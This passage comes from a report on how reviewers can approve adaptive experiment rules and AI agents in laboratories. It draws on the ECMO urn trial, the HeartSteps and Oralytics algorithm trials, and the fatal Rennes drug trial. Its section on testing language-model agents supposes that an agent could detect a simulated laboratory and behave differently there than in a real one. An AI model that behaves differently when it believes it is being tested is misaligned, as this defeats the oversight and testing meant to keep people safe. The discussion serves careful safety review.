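The scenarios should cover the plausible range of assumptions, and the sponsor should justify that range from earlier trials, publications or expert opinion. The sponsor should also simulate a simpler design for comparison, and report the spread of results as well as the average. The draft suggests that estimating the false-positive rate may take 100,000 or more simulated trials per scenario. If the true rate is 5%, an estimate from 1,000 simulated trials is usually within 1.4 percentage points of it, and one from 100,000 is usually within 0.14.

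The sponsor's report should include the code for any custom software, the starting seed and a discussion of the limitations of the results. It should also describe some individual simulated trials in full, including ones that reach different conclusions. A laboratory could easily adopt this last practice. A safety officer would probably learn more from ten complete simulated campaigns, with every experiment listed in order, than from a table of averages.

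The draft acknowledges that nobody can simulate every combination of the background quantities that affect the result, even in the simplest trial. It therefore calls for extra justification for designs that rely on simulation to establish their false-positive rate. In a laboratory, those quantities include instrument drift and impurities in a new batch of reagent.

Published trials suggest that practice falls well short of this. *Adaptive designs in clinical trials* (Ben-Eltriki, Rafiq and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 317 publications on adaptive drug and vaccine trials from 2010 to April 2020. Only 18 reported evaluating the design before the trial, 13 of them by simulation, and 135 specified all their criteria for adapting in advance. Some teams may have run simulations without reporting them, and most of the publications described early-phase trials, for which regulators ask for less.

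### No harm in 100,000 simulations

Suppose a laboratory simulates $N$ campaigns and none of them causes harm. If the true chance of harm per campaign is $p$, the chance of this clean record is $(1-p)^N$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ that makes a clean record only 5% likely:

$$(1-p)^N = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

If no failures occur in 100 campaigns, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3%. With 100,000 campaigns, it is about 0.003%. Simulated campaigns are easy to run in large numbers, so a laboratory can make this limit almost as small as it likes.

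But the limit applies to the real laboratory only if the simulator is right. Suppose the reviewer thinks there is a 5% chance that the simulator omits a real hazard, perhaps a by-product that slowly raises the pressure, and that this hazard would cause harm in one campaign in ten. That possibility adds 0.5 percentage points to the risk, more than 160 times the limit from 100,000 clean runs. Another million runs would not reduce it, because every run would omit the same hazard. After a few thousand clean runs, the laboratory would usually do better to check the simulator against real experiments than to run more simulations.

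### The 1985 ECMO trial

One medical trial shows that people can calculate a rule's behaviour correctly and still be surprised by the result. *Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure* (Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues, 1985) compared conventional treatment with extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), which adds oxygen to the blood outside the body while the lungs recover, in newborns who had at least an 80% chance of dying. The researchers thought they needed a randomised trial but were reluctant to withhold a possibly life-saving treatment from half the infants. Their university's review board approved an adaptive rule.

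The rule works like drawing balls from an urn that starts with one ECMO ball and one control ball. For each infant, the statisticians draw a ball at random, assign that treatment and put the ball back. They then add a ball for the same treatment if the infant survives, or for the other treatment if the infant dies. The better treatment therefore becomes more likely to be assigned as evidence builds up.

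The first infant received ECMO and survived. The second received conventional treatment and died. The urn then held three ECMO balls and one control ball. The next ten infants all received ECMO and survived, so the trial ended with 11 infants on ECMO and one control. Ware (1989) reports in *Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit* that the control was also the most severely ill infant in the study. Ware and his medical colleagues decided that the data did not justify routine use of ECMO.

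A reviewer could have foreseen this outcome with a short calculation. Take the theory most favourable to ECMO, in which it always succeeds and conventional treatment always fails. Every infant then adds an ECMO ball, so before draw $k$ the urn holds $k$ ECMO balls and one control ball, and the chance of drawing the control ball is $1/(k+1)$. Over $n$ draws,

$$P(\text{no controls}) = \frac12 \cdot \frac23 \cdots \frac{n}{n+1} = \frac{1}{n+1}, \qquad P(\text{exactly one}) = \frac{H_n}{n+1},$$

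where $H_n = 1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1n$. The chance of at most one control is therefore $(1+H_n)/(n+1)$. For 12 draws, this is 0.32.

But the trial randomised only the first ten of its 12 infants, as Ware confirms. Under its protocol, randomisation stopped once the statisticians had added ten balls of one kind, and later infants got the better treatment, so the last two received ECMO. With $n = 10$, the chance of at most one control rises to 0.36. Some later accounts, including *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026) and *Stabilizing Thompson Sampling with Null Hypothesis Bayesian Response-Adaptive Randomization* (2025), describe all 12 as randomised.

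Less extreme theories give lower figures. Ware planned his own later trial around survival rates of 80% with ECMO and 20% without it. At those rates, ECMO's failures put some control balls into the urn, and the chance of at most one control before randomisation stops is about 12%. A reviewer who thought the two theories equally likely would have put the chance at 24%, and under either theory the outcome was likely enough to plan for.

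The trial's designers had done calculations of this kind. Ware reports that they worked out the probabilities of different sequences of assignments and outcomes, and showed that ten infants would give at least a 95% chance of selecting the better treatment if survival rates differed by 40 percentage points or more. The rule did select the better treatment, as later trials confirmed. But the designers' calculations did not measure how often the trial would leave too few controls to persuade other doctors. A reviewer therefore has to think about which of a rule's operating characteristics to ask for.

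Bartlett and colleagues later wrote that they should have started with two or three pairs of balls. The table shows the effect this would have had over ten draws if ECMO always succeeds and conventional treatment always fails.

| Starting urn | Average number of controls | Chance of at most one control |
|---|---|---|
| One pair | 2.0 | 36% |
| Two pairs | 2.7 | 19% |
| Three pairs | 3.1 | 13% |
| No adaptation (a fair coin each time) | 5.0 | 1% |

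Under this theory every control infant dies, so a second pair of balls adds an average of 0.7 deaths and nearly halves the chance of an unconvincing trial. No statistical formula can decide whether that reduction justifies the extra deaths. However, the unconvincing Michigan trial also had a downside, because later trials assigned more infants to conventional treatment. Ware's trial randomised until one group had four deaths, by which time 10 infants had received conventional treatment. *Efficient randomized-adaptive designs* (2009) reports that a British trial assigned it to another 92, and attributes the Michigan trial's failure to the high variability of the urn rule. It is hard to know whether a more balanced first trial would have made the later ones unnecessary.

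*Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (2020) reports that researchers made little use of response-adaptive rules for 20 years after this episode, largely because of the controversy. One exception was a fluoxetine trial that used the same urn rule but began with a burn-in period to guarantee enough controls. A laboratory can similarly require some reference measurements before the software takes over.

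How a modern redesign performs still depends on the true survival rates. *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* computes stopping boundaries for an ECMO-like trial and plots eight simulated paths with survival rates of 80% and 20%, all of which end within ten stages. But if both treatments have a 20% survival rate, the same design wrongly declares ECMO better 13% of the time. A reviewer who saw only the eight paths would have no reason to suspect this error rate.

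### Learning algorithms in health trials

The urn rule is simple enough to work out with pencil and paper. Some recent health trials use algorithms that learn during the trial. These trials are probably the closest medical counterpart to an AI-guided laboratory, because software makes hundreds of decisions that nobody approves individually. Susan Murphy's group at Harvard has published unusually detailed accounts of how it checks such algorithms before a trial begins.

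HeartSteps is a phone app that suggests short walks. In its first trial, the app sent suggestions at random, so the data showed what people did both with and without a suggestion. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) describes how the researchers used those data to choose the second algorithm's inputs and to build simulated participants for testing it. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) describes a simulator for a forthcoming trial, also built with data from another trial that sent suggestions at random. Records from an ordinary self-driving laboratory would make a poorer simulator, because an optimiser mostly measures conditions already predicted to be good.

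*Personalized HeartSteps* (2019) reports tests of the algorithm for the second trial. The researchers divided the first trial's 37 participants into three groups. They tuned the algorithm on two groups and tested it on simulated versions of people in the third, then repeated this until each group had been the test group. The algorithm did better than a standard one for 29 of the 37 participants.

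The researchers then tested the algorithm on real people. Among the first eight pilot participants, the average number of steps in the half hour after each decision time rose by 125, but two participants' records showed faults in the algorithm. One participant was not responding to suggestions, yet the algorithm kept sending them with a probability between 0.2 and 0.4. Another responded well at first and began to tire of the suggestions around 10 July, but the algorithm did not start to cut back until about 16 July. The researchers began revising the algorithm. Their simulator had extended each person's 42 days of records to 90 by repeating randomly chosen days, so it contained no data on how people behave after six weeks.

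Later HeartSteps trials let researchers check how well simulators predict the next group of participants. In *A Diffusion-Model Subpopulation Digital Twin for Mobile Health Deployment*, Xu, Chang and colleagues (2026) treated each completed trial as if it had not yet happened and tried to predict its participants' hourly step counts. One simple simulator reused earlier people's real hourly records. They trained their own simulator, a neural network, on data from about 1,500 volunteers with activity trackers, then on earlier HeartSteps trials where these existed. They also used a language model in place of a human expert to forecast how the new group would differ.

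| Group to predict | Simple simulator's error | Neural network's error | Error of real data compared with itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart patients in Seattle | 9.65 | 10.22 | 7.93 |
| Overweight adults in Southern California, after the pandemic began | 10.81 | 8.34 | 8.30 |

The simple simulator was the better of the two for Seattle, where people's days resembled those in its source data, but the worst of all the simulators tested for California. A laboratory that validates its simulator on one family of reactions and then switches to another should expect something similar.

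A reviewer should also be cautious about the neural network's good score for California. On two measures, its simulated people differed from one another only about 30% as much as real people did, so it would be a poor guide to unusual participants, whom an algorithm may treat worst. Xu and colleagues replayed the suggestions participants had actually received and did not use the simulator to choose an algorithm for a live trial. They say they can't guarantee that it has learned the true effects of the suggestions.

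### When the software around the algorithm fails

Oralytics, another app from the same group, prompts people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth. Its algorithm decides twice a day for 70 days whether to send each participant a prompt. One person's prompts can therefore follow any of 2¹⁴⁰ (about 10⁴²) patterns, but the reachable set contains only two actions, "send" and "don't send". Neither is dangerous by itself. The main risk is sending so many prompts that people stop paying attention, or so few that the app has no effect.

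*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the main trial, which enrolled 79 people. Before it began, the researchers used simulations to decide whether the algorithm should learn from everyone's data together or from each person's separately, and they chose to pool the data. When they rebuilt the simulator from the trial's data, pooling still did better, but only slightly, with an average brushing score of 69.7 against 69.4.

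The researchers could not find problems with the servers by simulating participants. Seven engineering faults affected the algorithm during the trial, including two outages that each lasted two days and affected more than 20 people. The researchers had specified in advance what the system would do if something failed. A phone that could not get a new schedule of prompts used the last one it had received. If the software could not build a schedule, it chose each prompt with a probability of 0.5. If data arrived damaged, the algorithm stored them but did not learn from them. These fallbacks kept the trial within its registered protocol, though the researchers lost the data of 7 participants because of a separate fault.

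A reviewer who approves a laboratory's rule should also ask for its fallbacks, because they are part of the rule. Copying the fallbacks from Oralytics would be a mistake, because repeating yesterday's schedule is harmless for toothbrush reminders but may be dangerous for a reactor that has changed since yesterday.

In a companion paper, *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*, Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024) argue that an algorithm that keeps learning can be validated only after the trial ends, since its policy changes with each update. They therefore rely on monitoring during the trial. Staff checked daily whether anyone was getting too many or too few prompts, and the software sent alerts for faults that could harm participants, the data or the algorithm's ability to learn. After one alert, the team found that the growing number of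 participants had pushed the system over its limit on data requests per minute, a fault that a small pilot would probably have missed.

Even after the trial ended, its results were easy to misread. In one situation, the algorithm seemed to have learned that morning prompts helped people who brushed poorly. The researchers then simulated the trial 500 times, assuming no such benefit, and found that chance alone produced much the same pattern. A laboratory that judges its software by one successful campaign could also mistake chance for learning.

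### What tests can show about a language-model agent

A language-model agent is harder to test than any of these algorithms because the same history can lead it to different experiments on different runs. A reviewer therefore has to test each important history many times. If the agent makes no bad choices in 300 runs on one history, the 3/$N$ formula gives a 95% upper confidence limit of about 1% on its chance of making one there. In the Toronto replays described earlier, the agent found the best well in all three runs with a budget of 8 injections. Three runs are too few for the 3/$N$ formula, and the exact formula gives an upper limit of 63% on the chance of failure.

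The agent may also respond to details that a simulator leaves out. Bisection uses only "works" or "fails", but a language model may read the instrument's error messages, the sample names and the researcher's notes. A simulator that returns clean numbers tests the agent on histories it will rarely see in practice. If the agent can tell that the laboratory is simulated, it may behave differently there than in a real one, and more simulated runs will not correct the difference.

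If the agent requests a forbidden mixture in even one test run, that mixture is in its reachable set, but no number of clean runs can prove that a mixture is outside it. Reviewers should therefore use some test runs for histories chosen to cause trouble, such as a contaminated sample that looks like a breakthrough or a budget that is nearly exhausted, and keep these separate from the runs used to estimate ordinary behaviour. A laboratory that needs to be certain the agent can't carry out a particular experiment needs software that blocks the request, as in Toronto.

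Ordinary simulated runs are still useful for planning because they can show how many experiments the agent typically uses, which materials it tends to choose and how often it asks for help.

### The "reasonably anticipated" standard

In May 2024, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy set a standard for how much researchers must foresee when they work with dangerous pathogens and toxins. Its policy required additional review for work on listed agents that was "reasonably anticipated" to produce certain outcomes of concern. An outcome met this standard if relevant experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood". They did not have to be confident that it would happen, but a technically possible outcome did not count if it was highly unlikely.

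This standard depends on probability, so a reviewer must look beyond the most likely trajectory but need not review the whole reachable set. In the temperature search, an expert would presumably say that a test at setting 15 is reasonably anticipated if its chance is 1 in 8 but not if it is 1 in 16,384, although the rule can reach that setting in both cases. The policy set no numerical cutoff. It also covered work that did produce a listed outcome, even if no one had expected it, so researchers had to keep reassessing a project after it began.

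The standard works better for projects planned by people than for projects steered by software. Experts can usually say what a colleague's proposal is likely to produce. If they can't predict what a neural network will select, they may truthfully report that they don't anticipate any particular outcome, and a rule they can't interpret could then win approval more easily than one they can. A committee could avoid this by treating every outcome in the reachable set as anticipated until the laboratory gives evidence that the outcome is highly unlikely. The people who want to use the rule would then be responsible for predicting what it will do, and would have a reason to keep the reachable set small.

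The policy's future is unsettled. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, an executive order required the science office to revise or replace it within 120 days, and that deadline passed without a new policy. The order's definition of dangerous research refers to projects that "seek or achieve" certain outcomes. That wording is hard to apply to an adaptive campaign, because software can reach an outcome that no person sought, and nobody knows that a campaign has achieved it until the experiment is over. A laboratory should check which text is in force before relying on either.

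## Which risks go unseen when only the rule is approved

In January 2016 a healthy volunteer died in Rennes, France, after taking part in the first human trial of the drug BIA 10-2474. Reviewers had approved the trial's general method for choosing doses about six months earlier, but nobody outside the trial had approved the dose he took. The official inquiry reports are detailed enough to show which risks the reviewers could not have seen.

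### The trial in Rennes

BIA 10-2474 blocks FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down one of the body's own cannabis-like chemicals. The Portuguese company BIAL developed it, mainly for nerve pain, and hired the research company Biotrial to run the trial. The French medicines agency, ANSM, authorised the trial on 26 June 2015, and an ethics committee in Brest gave a favourable opinion on 3 July.

This approval covered several stages. Volunteers were in cohorts of eight, in which six received the drug and two a placebo. Those in the early cohorts took a single dose, which was raised from one cohort to the next, from 0.25 mg to 100 mg, without a serious adverse event. Later cohorts took a daily dose for ten days. ANSM's *Chronology of the evaluation and performance of the clinical trial* (2016) gives their dates.

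| Daily dose | Dates | Increase on previous cohort | Total over ten days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 mg | 6 to 15 October 2015 | | 25 mg |
| 5 mg | 28 October to 6 November | 2 times | 50 mg |
| 10 mg | 17 to 26 November | 2 times | 100 mg |
| 20 mg | 9 to 18 December | 2 times | 200 mg |
| 50 mg | from 6 January 2016 | 2.5 times | 500 mg planned |

On the fifth day at 50 mg, one volunteer fell ill and went to hospital that evening. He was in a coma the next day and died on 17 January. The five others on the drug took a sixth dose on the morning of 11 January, before Biotrial and BIAL halted the trial. All five later went to hospital, four of them with neurological symptoms, and two still had problems when they left.

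A committee of outside experts appointed by ANSM concluded in its *Report by the Temporary Specialist Scientific Committee* (2016) that the drug had caused the injuries, most likely by binding to something in the brain other than its target. The experts also thought the harm depended on the total dose. Nobody in the trial had previously taken more than 200 mg in total. The 50 mg cohort reached that figure on the fourth day and passed it on the fifth, when the first volunteer fell ill.

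### A dose missing from the protocol

BIAL's *Clinical Study Protocol N° BIA-102474-101* (2015) listed eight single doses and a rule for adding up to four more cohorts, each at a dose 50% higher than the last. A reviewer could calculate from this that the largest possible single dose was about 505 mg.

The protocol for the BIA 10-2474 trial did not specify the repeated doses. The trial team would choose them after considering safety, tolerability and the "available" pharmacokinetic results (how the drug's level in the blood changes over time). If the first four cohorts did not reach the maximum tolerated dose, the team could add up to four more cohorts. In *Statistical issues in first-in-human studies on BIA 10-2474*, Bird, Bailey and colleagues (2017) compared the protocol with what happened and noted that the protocol never mentioned a 50 mg dose.

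According to ANSM's experts, however, the trial had six planned repeated doses, ending at 50 mg and 100 mg. The protocol's synopsis and its section on dose selection contain no such list, so the experts may have been describing a schedule that BIAL drew up later.

The reviewers had not strictly approved a decision rule, because the protocol left the next dose to the judgement of BIAL and Biotrial. A supporter of policy approval could fairly argue that the Rennes trial shows the danger of approving an incomplete rule. A reviewer who approves a language-model agent with general instructions does much the same thing, because those instructions leave the choice of the next experiment to the agent's judgement.

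A complete rule might not have prevented the accident either. If the protocol had required the team to keep doubling the dose, the fifth cohort would have taken 40 mg a day and passed the 200 mg total on the sixth day instead of the fifth. If the protocol had contained the experts' six doses, the reviewers might well have accepted them, since they had already accepted a 2.5-fold jump from 40 mg to 100 mg in the list of single doses.

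A limit on repeated doses could have helped more. The protocol had one for the food stage, which tested whether a meal changed the drug's effects. The daily dose there was not to exceed "33 % of the MTD or the maximum dose given" in the single-dose stage, where MTD stands for the maximum tolerated dose. The highest single dose was 100 mg, so the stricter reading set a ceiling of 33 mg. Applied to the repeated doses, that ceiling would have ruled out 50 mg. But the sentence can also mean a ceiling of 100 mg, which would have allowed 50 mg. The food stage used 40 mg, which is acceptable on one reading and a breach on the other.

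BIAL asked for one change to the protocol during the trial. According to ANSM, it was a new name for the investigator, and the ethics committee approved it on 4 November 2015. BIAL needed outside review for that change but not for giving a dose 2.5 times the previous one.

### The review that merging the stages removed

Drug companies commonly combine single-dose and repeated-dose stages in one protocol, and French rules allowed it. But Bird and colleagues point out that if BIAL had applied for the repeated-dose stage separately, it would have had to show the reviewers the single-dose results to justify going on. Under the combined protocol, only BIAL and Biotrial received those results.

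The ethics committee had tried to keep a small part of that review. The government inspectors d'Autume and Duhamel (2016) report in *Enquête sur des incidents graves* that the committee asked to validate the volunteers' information documents for the later stages once the doses were known. Biotrial declined because the schedule was "very tight", and offered to send the doses for information only. The committee still gave a favourable opinion.

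Its request concerned the documents, not the doses, so it might have changed nothing. But someone outside the trial would have read the 50 mg figure before a volunteer took that dose. The volunteers learned their dose only orally and had no written schedule to compare it with.

### Blood results from two cohorts earlier

For single doses, the protocol allowed blood results to lag by one dose, so the team would review the second cohort's results before starting the fourth. The team did the same with repeated doses from 10 mg onwards. When it chose 50 mg, the latest blood results came from volunteers on 10 mg.

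When doses double with each cohort and results lag by one cohort, the team has to predict effects at four times the last measured dose. At Rennes the final step was larger, so the team was predicting effects at five times the last measured dose. The protocol allowed this because it referred only to "available" results, which excluded any that had not yet arrived.

The inspectors reconstructed the reasoning for the 50 mg dose. In the 10 mg cohort, the drug had built up by a factor of about 1.7 over repeated doses. If the same factor applied at 50 mg, exposure would be similar to that from a single dose of 85 mg (50 × 1.7). Volunteers had already taken single doses of 100 mg without notable side effects, so 50 mg a day looked safe.

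In the simplest model of how the body clears a drug, the build-up depends only on the half-life $h$, the number of hours the body takes to remove half of what remains. With one dose every 24 hours, the peak level eventually reaches

$$R = \frac{1}{1-2^{-24/h}}$$

times the peak from a single dose.

| Half-life | Build-up factor | Single dose with the same peak as 50 mg a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 1.23 | 62 mg |
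| 18.7 hours | 1.70 | 85 mg |
| 24 hours | 2.00 | 100 mg |
| 36 hours | 2.70 | 135 mg |
| 48 hours | 3.41 | 171 mg |

The comparison with 100 mg therefore fails if the half-life is longer than a day. Bird and colleagues make the same point about the 50 mg dose. ANSM's experts found signs that the half-life did lengthen at higher doses. In the 50 mg cohort, levels in some volunteers were still rising slightly at the fifth and sixth doses, and the experts saw the same pattern, less clearly, at 20 mg. BIAL's experts disagreed and thought the available data had supported doses below 100 mg. The inspectors said they could not settle the dispute.

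The 50 mg cohort began about 40 days after the 10 mg cohort finished, but only 19 days after the 20 mg cohort did. Waiting only three more weeks would have given the laboratory as long to analyse the 20 mg samples as it had for the 10 mg ones. Those results might not have changed the decision, though, because the experts suspected that the drug had built up in the brain, where a blood test would not fully show it.

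### Stopping criteria that needed six ill volunteers

The protocol set four criteria for halting dose increases. One required severe, drug-related adverse events of the same kind in at least 4 volunteers in a cohort. The other three covered laboratory abnormalities, vital signs and heart traces, and each required drug-related changes in at least 6 volunteers. Only 6 people in each cohort received the drug, so meeting any of these three criteria required all 6 to be affected.

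A reviewer could have worked out how rarely such criteria would apply. If the drug harms each treated volunteer independently with probability $p$, the chance that at least $m$ of the 6 are affected is

$$\sum_{j=m}^{6}\binom{6}{j}p^j(1-p)^{6-j}.$$

| Chance of harm per treated volunteer | At least 1 affected | At least 3 | At least 4 | All 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 88% | 26% | 7% | 0.07% |
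| 50% | 98% | 66% | 34% | 1.6% |
| 80% | over 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 26% |

If a drug harmed half the people who took it, the 4-volunteer criterion would fail to stop the increase about two times in three. The inspectors found that other protocols used a threshold of a third of the cohort, or 3 people in a cohort of 8.

These were minimum criteria. The team could stop earlier on its own judgement, but that returns the decision to the people running the trial. The criteria also covered only the move to the next dose, and the protocol had no instructions for halting a cohort already under way. A "severe" event prevents someone from carrying on normal activities, while a "serious" one threatens life or requires hospital treatment, among other things. The protocol had no threshold for serious events.

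That gap mattered on the morning of 11 January. The first volunteer had been in hospital more than ten hours, and his condition was getting worse. Biotrial's staff gave the others their sixth dose at about 8:00 and phoned the hospital at about 9:00. One member of the team told the inspectors that nobody had asked themselves the question. The inspectors said Biotrial had committed a major breach of its duty to protect the volunteers by not seeking news of him before dosing the others. Biotrial replied that no specific rule required it to ask and that the hospital should have kept it informed.

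### Who decided what counted as a side effect

A rule that responds to side effects works only if someone recognises them. Two volunteers in the 10 mg cohort each had blurred vision twice, for ten to thirty minutes at a time. The monitoring committee, whose members came from BIAL and Biotrial, judged this unrelated to the drug, and the trial moved on to 20 mg. Bird and colleagues note that such committees must include independent members in later-stage trials, but not in early trials of this kind.

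The judgement was not obviously careless. ANSM's experts distinguished the symptom from double vision, which has a specific meaning in neurology, and noted that it did not recur at higher doses. Even knowing what happened later, the inspectors did not think the symptom should have led to a suspension either. But they thought a visual symptom from a drug acting on the brain should have led to closer neurological monitoring.

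Accounts of one of these volunteers still conflict. Bird and colleagues cite reports in the newspaper *Le Figaro* that a later brain scan showed a stroke, possibly from around the time of the trial. ANSM's experts reported no scan abnormalities likely to be linked to the drug in anyone outside the 50 mg cohort. If the newspaper was right, the trial's most important result may have been recorded as an unrelated event, and any rule would then have used incorrect data.

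The reviewers also depended on BIAL's summary of the animal studies. ANSM's experts found many errors in it, including a chart that left out gabapentin, an existing painkiller that had clearly outperformed BIA 10-2474 in the same test. Outsourcing-Pharma's *BIA 10-2474* (2016) raised the possibility that reviewers had seen only the summary, and that the full reports might have revealed problems the company had missed.

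### A safety argument that the results had overtaken

BIAL chose 100 mg as the main ceiling for single doses because it corresponded to a dose that had caused no observed harm in rats. ANSM's experts checked the calculation and got 96 mg. The animal data also suggested that people would need 10 to 40 mg to block FAAH completely, so 100 mg was a fairly modest multiple of a useful dose.

People turned out to be far more sensitive. A dose of 0.25 mg blocked about half the enzyme's activity, and 5 mg blocked almost all of it. So 100 mg was about 20 times a fully effective dose, and 50 mg about 10 times. A higher dose could hardly block the enzyme any further, but it could make the drug bind to other molecules.

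The experts acknowledged that the reviewers could not have known this in June 2015. But volunteers took the single 5 mg dose in August, more than four months before the 50 mg cohort began. The experts thought the team should have reconsidered the dose plan in light of the human results.

The protocol based dose increases on safety, tolerability and blood levels, but not on enzyme activity. The trial could therefore produce evidence against its own safety case without triggering a change of plan. This can happen even when everyone follows the rule perfectly, because the reviewer decides which results matter before seeing any of them.

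### Would approval of each cohort have stopped it?

If ANSM had required separate approval for every cohort, and BIAL had classified the symptoms the same way, the January request would have reported no serious adverse events, two cases of blurred vision judged unrelated to the drug, and an expected exposure below a level that volunteers had already tolerated. A reviewer who accepted this would probably have approved the 50 mg dose.

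The reviewers' record is not reassuring. Neither ANSM nor the ethics committee had commented on the dose increases or objected to the 6-volunteer criteria, which were in the document they approved. The committee handled 172 requests of all kinds in 2014 with unpaid members, a half-time secretary and a half-time scientific assistant. Biotrial had submitted 55 of the 72 drug protocols the committee reviewed between 2013 and 2015, and the inspectors worried that such a close relationship could make the committee less vigilant. A new request for each cohort would have added to the committee's workload.

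A request for separate approval would still have had to state the 50 mg dose. A competent reviewer might have asked why the dose increases were getting larger, where the 20 mg blood results were, and why healthy people needed ten times the dose that blocked the enzyme. Each question had a factual answer that did not depend on how anyone had classified the blurred vision. Separate approval would therefore have given the reviewers a real chance to stop the 50 mg cohort, though it is hard to say that they would have done so.

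Committee review would not have prevented the sixth dose, because no committee meets between a Sunday evening and 8:00 on Monday. Staggering the volunteers' start dates might have helped. If one volunteer had started a day before the rest and fallen ill on his fifth day, the others would have taken only four doses. Each would have received 200 mg in total, which the previous cohort had tolerated over ten days, instead of 300 mg. But this would have worked only if Biotrial had stopped dosing as soon as the first volunteer went to hospital.

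### TGN1412

Ten years earlier, in 2006, a London trial tested TGN1412, an antibody developed by the German company TeGenero, under a much more specific plan that reviewers had approved. In the first cohort of eight healthy men, six received the drug and two received a placebo. All six who received the drug had a severe reaction called a cytokine release storm, a dangerous surge of immune signals.

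The injuries in this trial came from the first dose, not from anything hidden by an adaptive rule. The reviewers had approved the interval of only 10 minutes between volunteers. The researchers had listed a cytokine release storm as a possible serious reaction but presumed it was unlikely. The failure was a wrong prediction about a single, concrete experiment, which is the kind of prediction reviewers must make when they approve experiments individually.

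However, the reviewers had treated eight people as one experiment. At 10-minute intervals, all eight receive their doses within 70 minutes, so a reaction that takes longer to appear comes too late to stop any of the doses. Waiting for the first person's results could have limited the injuries to one person. The Rennes protocol had the same 10-minute interval. It added a 24-hour gap after the first two volunteers, but only in the first cohort, which received the lowest dose.

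Michael Eddleston, who co-wrote an editorial on the French trial, told Outsourcing-Pharma that the starting doses of both drugs appeared far too high. ANSM's experts called the 0.25 mg starting dose careful because it was about 1/400 of the dose that animal studies suggested was safe. Both views are defensible, since even that small dose blocked half the enzyme. But nobody reported harm at 0.25 mg, and a high starting dose explains the injuries from TGN1412 much better than those in Rennes.

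### What the European guideline changed

The London trial led to a European guideline on first-in-human trials. According to Bird and colleagues, consultation weakened the guideline. The draft stated that trials of high-risk drugs "should" begin by dosing people one after another within each cohort. The final version said it was "usually" appropriate to give the first dose to one person, with further doses in sequence.

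After Rennes, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) issued a revised draft in November 2016. This draft made four changes that bear directly on the French trial:

- One person should receive the drug before the others in every cohort, and not only in the first.
- The team should review all relevant data from one cohort before dosing the next, preferably together with the data from all earlier cohorts.
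- The review should cover the drug's effects on the body as well as its blood levels and side effects.
- The team should compare the results with stopping criteria set in advance, including limits on exposure.

Under the second change, safety data could not be late, but the draft accepted that a smaller set of blood-level results might be justifiable in some cases. Bird and colleagues called the draft a substantial improvement but still too lenient about the time left between participants and between cohorts. They wanted regulators to judge the precautions for each cohort separately, and said that an approved protocol should never leave dose levels wholly unspecified. All four had served on the Royal Statistical Society's working party after TGN1412, so they were partly defending their own earlier recommendations. The EMA adopted the final revised guideline in 2017.

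France's health minister accepted all 19 of the inspectors' recommendations, according to Le Quotidien du Pharmacien's *Biotrial doit fournir un plan d'action*. She also gave Biotrial one month to produce a plan for preventing a repeat. If it failed to do so, it would lose its authorisation to run early trials at the site.

### The same gaps in an AI-guided laboratory

Most laboratory campaigns have no volunteers, and a ruined sample matters far less than an injured person. The comparison with the Rennes trial is closest for experiments that could hurt staff or release something dangerous. Each gap at Rennes has a plausible counterpart in those experiments, and a reviewer could look for it before approving a rule.

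| Gap at Rennes | Laboratory counterpart | What a reviewer could ask for |
|---|---|---|
| The protocol listed no repeated doses | A plan allows "follow-up reactions" without naming the reagents | The most hazardous experiment that the wording permits |
| The trial's own team classified the side effects | The agent labels a pressure spike as a sensor fault, so the stopping rule ignores it | Access to the raw readings for someone outside the campaign |
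| The blood results were two cohorts old | A robot starts new batches while a slow test of the last one is still running | The longest delay between an experiment and the choices that depend on it |
| One approval covered two stages | One approval covers drops in a well plate and litres in a reactor | The evidence that the later stage would need if submitted alone |
| Human results overtook the animal data | Early runs release ten times the predicted heat, but the limits stay the same | The result that would prove the safety argument wrong |

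These laboratory cases are hypothetical, but there are two milder real examples, neither of which hurt anyone. The Toronto agent itself decided why two wells had given no usable data, and the HeartSteps algorithm was slow to respond when a participant tired of its suggestions.

Three further risks deserve particular attention when software chooses the experiments, apart from the way small risks add up over a long campaign.

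**The objective can lead towards danger.** The Rennes rule let the team keep raising the dose until volunteers could no longer tolerate it, so it was designed to approach harm. Bird and colleagues cite a press report that the volunteer who died had told his partner that the team chose 50 mg over 40 mg because it expected too little effect at 40 mg. An optimiser can also move towards harm without anyone intending it, as in the simulated slot machine whose most profitable arms were the most likely to explode.

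A reviewer who considers only the average permitted experiment will underestimate the risk of a policy that searches for high yields. Suppose 10 of 1,000 permitted recipes could burst the vessel, and all 10 are among the 50 with the highest yield. A recipe chosen at random from the full 1,000 has a 1% chance of being dangerous. Once the search has narrowed to the top 50, a recipe chosen at random from those has a 20% chance, even though the policy has stayed within the approved limits.

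Some hazards appear only in the results. BIAL tested its drug in four animal species, and the experts found nothing in those studies that should have prevented human testing. Companies had developed about ten similar drugs without seeing this kind of injury. The US regulator later concluded that no other drug of this type shared the toxicity, according to CenterWatch's *FDA finds U.S. drugs related to French BIA 10-2474 do not pose ...*. A reviewer who had studied the whole class of drugs would have had more reason to believe, wrongly, that this one was safe.

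A laboratory looking for new compounds will regularly make substances that nobody has tested. Its rule can respond to an unexpected hazard only if an instrument or a person detects it, and the mass spectrometer in the *Safe-SDL* by-product case could not detect the hazard. The Rennes team relied mainly on ordinary side-effect reports to find problems with thinking or behaviour, although some trials of similar drugs had used dedicated tests.

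Dangerous knowledge is even harder to contain than a toxic sample, which a laboratory can destroy, because the laboratory cannot withdraw a result that people have already read. A rule that sends every result straight to a shared database may publish dangerous information before anyone has recognised the hazard.

The model that selects experiments can change during a campaign. Snapp and Brown made their mid-campaign changes to the software themselves. A laboratory that uses a commercial language model may have less control, because the supplier can replace the model between one night's run and the next. The reviewer would then have test results only for the old version.

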